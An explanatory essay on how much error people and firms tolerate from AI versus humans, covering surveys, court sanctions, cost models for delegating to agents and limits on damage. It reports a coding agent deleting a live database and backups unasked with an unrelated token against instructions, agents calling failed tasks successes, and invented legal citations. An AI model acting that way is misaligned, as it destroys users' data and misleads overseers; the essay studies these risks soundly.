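In the Copenhagen hospital survey by Lenskjold and colleagues, the acceptable error rate averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The survey is unusual because it asked the same respondents about both. They answered on their phones at a morning conference, and they included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists.

The evidence for a gap is fairly weak. Only 45 people answered both questions, and the researchers excluded one who would have accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

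The knee osteoarthritis algorithm had an error rate of 13% in an earlier validation study, which is more than the hospital's staff would accept from AI. Human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of similar judgements. That rate is close to what the staff would accept from people, but about twice what they would accept from AI.

*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports interviews in Sweden that suggest why people may be less forgiving of machines. Participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they considered human mistakes understandable but expected healthcare technology to work without errors. Two participants also said that an AI system could repeat the same mistake across many patients, whereas one radiologist having a bad day would miss only a few cancers.

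Many surgeons also set a high standard for AI. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of German surgeons, asked how well AI would have to perform in screening for disease. About 24% wanted it to match the average specialist with 10 to 15 years of experience, 23% wanted it to do better than that specialist, and 18% wanted it to beat specialists with more than 15 years of experience. They expected even more of AI that helps to decide on treatment. These answers do not give an error rate, and a surgeon who overestimates specialists' accuracy will demand more of AI than the comparison implies.

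The preference for human work may be weaker when people have to weigh it against other things. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* used conjoint analysis, in which people rank whole packages of features, such as who makes a decision, how often it is wrong and whether anyone checks it. The error rate and the presence of a checker mattered much more to the patients than whether a person or AI made the decision, and they had almost no preference between a human and an AI checker. Yet some patients wrote in their comments that AI should not be used at all, and others wanted a person to make the final decision with AI support.

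Asking people directly about AI may therefore exaggerate how differently they would treat it in practice. The ranking exercise is closer to a real choice, because patients usually have to choose between complete services.

The error rate that people say they would accept can change once they use a system. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists and radiographers in the UK's National Health Service discussed software that flags suspicious chest X-rays. Before using it, they expected many false alarms and thought they would accept a certain number, because they preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. Afterwards, few found the actual level of false alarms acceptable. A single acceptable error rate does not distinguish false alarms from missed cases, which may need separate limits.

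### Invented citations in court

Courts have almost no tolerance for citations invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT in a brief, and kept defending the citations after the court questioned them. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary panel for citing a single decision that did not exist.

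Courts impose these penalties as much for failing to check as for the error itself. Federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing, and looking up a case is quick. The judge in *Mata* saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. The court therefore applies its standard to the finished filing, and a lawyer may use a tool that often invents cases as long as no invented case reaches the court.

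Strictness also depends on the kind of error. It is easy to prove that a case was invented, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a real case means. In medical journals, about 8% of cited claims misrepresent their sources, usually without penalty for the authors. Courts can sanction lawyers only for the invented citations that someone notices.

### What companies let agents do unreviewed

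Companies show some of their tolerance for error in what they let agents do without human review. In August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies about changes to production systems, the live software that customers and staff use. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. The figure in July was 75%.

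The 56% combines current practice with plans. Only 32% already allowed such changes, and they limited this to specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building systems to allow them. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42%.

The survey is weak evidence of a trend. It had 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose whether to take part, so the sample was not random, and different groups answered each month. Plumb notes that the figure also fell among people with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so the larger share of such people in August does not explain the drop. However, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%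 over the same month. Companies are unlikely to have changed their tools that quickly, which suggests the July and August respondents came from rather different organisations.

Companies may also allow unreviewed changes without fully trusting the automated checks. Of the 157 enterprises covered by VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in July, two-thirds allowed agent changes to reach production on automated evaluation alone or were working towards it, but only one in twenty fully trusted such evaluation. Among the August respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% reported that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous year. This is a share of organisations, so it does not show how often an approved change fails.

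Other surveys suggest that people still check most of what agents do. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, respondents reported that a person verifies 69% of the decisions AI agents make. Only 13% of respondents relied exclusively on fully autonomous agents. Records of actual work can differ from such estimates. In the GitHub data, most AI-generated pull requests had no review.

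Companies continue to invest in AI after it makes costly mistakes. *AI Mistakes Already Impacting Business, Say IT Leaders* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 IT decision-makers and 1,250 office workers for the software company GoTo. About a quarter of the IT decision-makers reported that AI mistakes had affected customers, clients or profits, but nine in ten of all respondents wanted their company to maintain or increase its AI spending. They may think the benefits outweigh the damage, or expect the technology to improve.

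None of these surveys asked how many wrong changes or decisions a company would accept from an agent. Researchers at Princeton University recommend that organisations set minimum thresholds for an agent's consistency and safety before they deploy it, much as aviation does. A rule that lets low-risk agents act without review limits the harm from each error but not how often the agents may be wrong.

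## When an agent is accurate enough to delegate to

An AI agent can make more mistakes than a person and still be the cheaper choice, because the decision also depends on what the work, the review and the remaining errors cost. For each item of work:

expected cost = cost of doing the work + cost of review + residual error rate × loss per error

A company should delegate when this sum is lower for the agent than for a person. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a similar formula to choose between AI models, with an added price for delay and for each question a model declines to answer.

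### A routine task

Suppose a clerk gets 2% of supplier invoices wrong with no review, and an agent gets 5% wrong. Reviewing the agent's work lowers its error rate to 1% if the review catches 80% of the errors, but only to 2.5% if it catches half. Measured catch rates are often closer to half.

The prices here are illustrative. The clerk earns $30 an hour and takes four minutes per invoice, which comes to $2.00. The agent costs $0.10 per invoice, and a one-minute review costs $0.50. Each error that gets through costs the company $100. The expected costs per invoice are:

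- clerk without review: $2.00 + 0.02 × $100 = $4.00
- agent without review: $0.10 + 0.05 × $100 = $5.10
- agent with a 50% catch rate: $0.60 + 0.025 × $100 = $3.10
- agent with an 80% catch rate: $0.60 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.60

Without review, the agent costs more overall than the clerk, even though its work costs one-twentieth as much. If review catches 50% of its errors, the agent costs less than the clerk, because the company saves $1.40 on labour and loses only $0.50 more to errors.

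Setting the cost of the reviewed agent equal to the cost of the clerk gives the catch rate at which the company should be indifferent:

break-even catch rate = 0.6 − ($28 ÷ loss per error)

At a loss of $100 per error, this is 32%. The table shows how the percentage changes with the loss. Its last column is for a clerk whose work gets the same review as the agent's.

| Loss per error | Break-even catch rate | Clerk, no review | Agent, 50% caught | Agent, 80% caught | Clerk, 80% caught |
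|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | None needed | $2.20 | $0.85 | $0.70 | $2.54 |
| $100 | 32% | $4.00 | $3.10 | $1.60 | $2.90 |
| $1,000 | 57% | $22.00 | $25.60 | $10.60 | $6.50 |

If review catches 50% of the agent's errors, the agent is cheaper than the unreviewed clerk only if an error costs less than $280. The break-even catch rate never rises above 60%, because at 60% the agent's remaining error rate equals the clerk's 2%.

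However, a company that loses $1,000 per error would probably review the clerk's work too. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in both the clerk's and the agent's work, the clerk is cheaper whenever an error costs more than about $317. The fair comparison is therefore between the best arrangement for the agent and the best arrangement for the person.

The cost of review can matter as much as the catch rate. If each error cost $100 and reviewers caught 80% of them, increasing review time from one minute to four would raise the agent's cost from $1.60 to $3.10. Cook points out that the cost of review depends on who does it. An experienced programmer can fairly easily find errors in AI-written code if they could have written the code themselves, but a non-programmer can't.

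Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most capable model, because errors cost far more than running the model. In the invoice example, if each error costs $100 and half of errors are caught, a model that costs ten times as much ($1.00) but gets only 2% wrong would lower the total cost from $3.10 to $2.50. If each error costs $10, the cheaper model would be the better choice.

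An agent could also pass doubtful invoices to the clerk. At $100 per error, the clerk's total cost is $4.00 per invoice, so an unreviewed agent should hand over any invoice that it has more than about a 4% chance of getting wrong. This works only if the agent can estimate that chance.

### Putting a price on an error

The loss per error is often the least certain number in the calculation. Zellinger and Thomson illustrate this with medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average malpractice payout, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and a genuine error behind two-thirds of lawsuits. They also assume that 1% of diagnoses are wrong. The price of a wrong diagnosis is then:

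$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100 ≈ $333

They also give the figure as "about $1,000", three times the result of their own calculation. If only 0.1% of diagnoses were wrong, the same method would give $3,333, ten times their result. A tenfold difference was enough to reverse the decision about the invoices.

The estimate includes only the cost of lawsuits, and most misdiagnosed patients never sue, so a hospital that used it would leave out almost all of the harm to patients. Whoever sets a price on an error therefore has to decide whose losses to include.

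### Repeated attempts at long tasks

On a long task, an agent may fail outright, and someone then has to start again. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate what a correct result costs on average:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If an attempt costs $700 and half of all attempts succeed, each success costs $1,400 on average. Erol and colleagues compare this with the cost of hiring an expert, who they assume is almost always right. This calculation requires attempts to be independent, and it leaves out the cost of checking which ones succeeded.

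*The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, adds the cost of human review and links the chance of success to the length of the task. By default, an agent takes 80 actions, at $0.22 each, for every hour the task would take a person, and the person costs $150 an hour. The default 50% time horizon of 5 hours is out of date, so the table uses the same formulas with a horizon of 40 hours, which is closer to that of the latest models. The table also assumes that reviewing an attempt takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task.

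| Length of task | Person | Agent, no review | Agent with review, constant hazard rate | Agent with review, Weibull shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $162 | $437 | $477 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $1,408 | $3,808 | $3,808 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $5,632 | $15,232 | $11,741 |
| 160 hours | $24,000 | $45,056 | $121,856 | $47,441 |

The reviewed agent is much cheaper on a one-day task and more expensive on a month-long one. On a two-week task, whether it is cheaper depends on which curve describes its failures.

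Review accounts for 63% of the cost of using the agent in these examples, so cheaper AI would help only up to a point. If reviewers earn the same wage as the people who would otherwise do the work, delegation saves money only when the agent's success rate is higher than the time review takes as a share of the time a person would need to do the task. If review takes 20% as long as doing the task, an agent that succeeds on fewer than 20% of tasks loses money even if it is free.

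*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reviewing AI work on 220 of the benchmark's professional tasks. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361, while assessing an AI version took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert if quality is ignored. The paper then assumed that an expert would review GPT-5's work and redo the task unless the AI version was better than the human one, which it was 39% of the time. Under that assumption, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper than using the expert alone. With GPT-4o, whose version was better 12.5% of the time, the same process cost more than using no AI.

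These models are old, but the cost of review also limits how much better ones can save. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate applied to these tasks, the work would be about 1.6 times cheaper before counting the cost of running the model. Even an AI system that always won could make it only 4.2 times cheaper, because having a person review each result would still cost $86. The method understates the savings because it treats many usable results as failures and leaves out the cost of reviewing human work.

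Repeating a failed attempt often helps less than the formula implies, because an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on the same task. A safer plan is to let the agent try once and have a person do the task if it fails. For the 40-hour task, the attempt costs $704, the review costs $1,200 and, half the time, the person costs $6,000. The average total is $4,904, which is still less than the $6,000 for having a person do the task from the start.

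The cost of running an agent can also rise steeply near the limit of its abilities. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of 2025 models to estimate agents' cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it failed half the time. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates and may be several times too high. The figures are also based on the largest budget allowed per task, and many successful runs cost less.

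Correcting errors at each step can keep the cost of long tasks down. Meyerson and colleagues projected how much different models would cost to use on the million-move puzzle that AI agents solved by voting. Of the proprietary models, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected total, although another had a lower price per token and a third made fewer errors per step.

### Failures that nobody notices

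The cost per success is accurate only if someone recognises every failure. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its 40-hour tasks, while a person would succeed at all of them for $6,000 each. Suppose also that reviewers accept all good results and some bad ones, and that the agent tries again after each rejection.

| Failures that reviewers catch | Cost per accepted result | Accepted results that are failures | Loss per unnoticed failure above which the person is cheaper |
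|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,808 | 0% | — |
| 80% | $3,173 | 17% | About $17,000 |
| 50% | $2,539 | 33% | About $10,400 |
| No review | $704 | 50% | About $10,600 |

Poor review makes the agent look cheaper, because the company pays for fewer repeat attempts. A manager who watches only spending would prefer reviewers who catch half of the failures to reviewers who catch them all. Catching half is barely worth it here, since the review costs $1,200 per attempt and a third of the accepted results are still failures. The agent's own report can't replace review, because agents describe most of their failed tasks as successes.

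### The case for the human error rate as the standard

Many people would require only that an agent be as accurate as the person it replaces. The best argument for this is that the organisation already allows for that error rate in its prices, insurance and complaints procedures. If the agent makes no more errors and each one does the same damage, the organisation saves on labour without losing accuracy.

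Under a stricter standard, the organisation also keeps making errors it could avoid. Suppose clerks process 100,000 invoices a year and get 2% wrong, while a reviewed agent would get 1% wrong. If the company waits for an agent with an error rate of 0.1%, it accepts 1,000 extra errors for every year it waits.

Under the cost rule, the agent can have a higher error rate than the clerk and still be cheaper. At $100 per error, the reviewed agent costs less than the unreviewed clerk as long as its residual error rate is below 3.4%. It is harder to tell whether an agent that matches the human error rate could still be the worse choice.

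### Errors in unexpected places

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that strangeness, not number, distinguishes AI errors from human ones. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge or when they are tired, and they often admit when they don't know something. Language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, on easy and hard subjects alike, and sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

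An agent's work would be more expensive to check than a person's, even at the same error rate, if the person's errors were concentrated in visibly difficult tasks and the agent's were spread evenly. Suppose 10% of invoices are visibly complicated and contain 80% of a clerk's errors. A reviewer who checks only those invoices and catches 80% of the errors in them finds 64% of all the clerk's errors, for a tenth of the cost of a full review. If the agent's errors are spread evenly across all invoices, the same check finds only 8% of them.

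Schneier and Sanders give examples but no measurements. AI errors do cluster, for example on long software tasks, but a manager may not be able to predict where all the clusters will be. To find them, a company can record where its own agent makes mistakes and concentrate review there.

Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge similarities between human and AI errors. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers to a survey. Some checks are easier with AI, because you can ask a model the same question many times, which would annoy a person.

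### One fault in every copy

A clerk's mistake usually affects only that clerk's work. *human error is ok machine madness is a no no why* (2026) argues that a model that has learned something wrong can repeat the error in every codebase it works on.

An average error rate does not show whether errors are spread across years or concentrated in one. If a company processes 100,000 invoices a year, clerks who each get 2% wrong, independently, will make about 2,000 errors every year. An agent that normally makes no errors but has a 2% chance each year of a fault that spoils every invoice also averages 2,000 errors a year. A company that can absorb 2,000 errors every year might not survive 100,000 in a single year.

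Human errors can be systematic too. A clerk who misunderstands a tax rule applies it wrongly every time, and a faulty written procedure causes the same mistake whenever someone follows it. But a model's systematic error can affect more work, because a company may have dozens of clerks with different misunderstandings but use one model for all its invoices.

Repetition also makes a fault easier to find and correct. If a fault affects 5% of invoices, an auditor who checks a random sample of 59 will very probably find it, and a single correction can then fix every copy of the agent. A company can also release a new version in stages. If the new version handles 1% of the invoices at first, a fault that spoils every invoice it handles will affect about 1,000 a year instead of 100,000, provided that someone checks the results before expanding its use.

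### Rare errors with large losses

Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. The experts rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The study's cost comparison does not include the damage from such errors.

As a rough calculation, if GPT-5 loses 61% of the time, about 1.8% of its results are catastrophic. If reviewers miss a fifth of those, about one task in 270 does catastrophic damage. GPT-5 saved about $54 per task, so an average loss of about $15,000 per catastrophe would cancel the saving. The researchers did not measure how often the human professionals' work was catastrophic, so the calculation does not show that people are safer.

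An incident in April 2026 shows how a routine task can lead to a loss of this kind. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April, a coding agent was working in the company's test environment when a login problem stopped it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder describes what followed in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

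1. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
2. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
3. It sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
4. The command deleted the live customer database and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds.

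The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the deleted data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane on Sunday, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane still planned to use AI every day.

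Crane also published a message in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

In an error rate, this deletion counts as one error, the same as a mistyped invoice. In the invoice example, the agent with an 80% catch rate saves $2.40 per invoice compared with the unreviewed clerk. A one in 100,000 chance of losing $240,000 on each invoice would cancel that saving. A company would have to process about 300,000 invoices without such a loss to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than that.

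### Limits on the loss

Since a company can't easily measure the chance of a rare disaster, it makes sense to limit the damage instead. If backups and restricted permissions kept the largest possible loss to $10,000, a one in 100,000 chance of losing that much would add only $0.10 to the expected cost of each invoice.

Several such limits were missing or incomplete at PocketOS. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that route. Railway had also kept separate backups at another site, which made the recovery possible.

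Crane and Railway disagree about which permissions were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab states that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. A token that could change only web domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided, because the hosting system would have enforced the limit. Crane's instructions prohibited destructive actions, but the agent carried out the deletion anyway.

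These limits also protect against human errors. Railway's system would have executed the same command from an employee with the same token. The objection that rare AI errors can be very damaging is therefore partly an objection to giving any worker, human or AI, more access than the job requires.

Backups help only if they exist and work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. Backups also can't undo some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger. A person should approve actions like that beforehand, even if the agent's error rate is lower than a human's.
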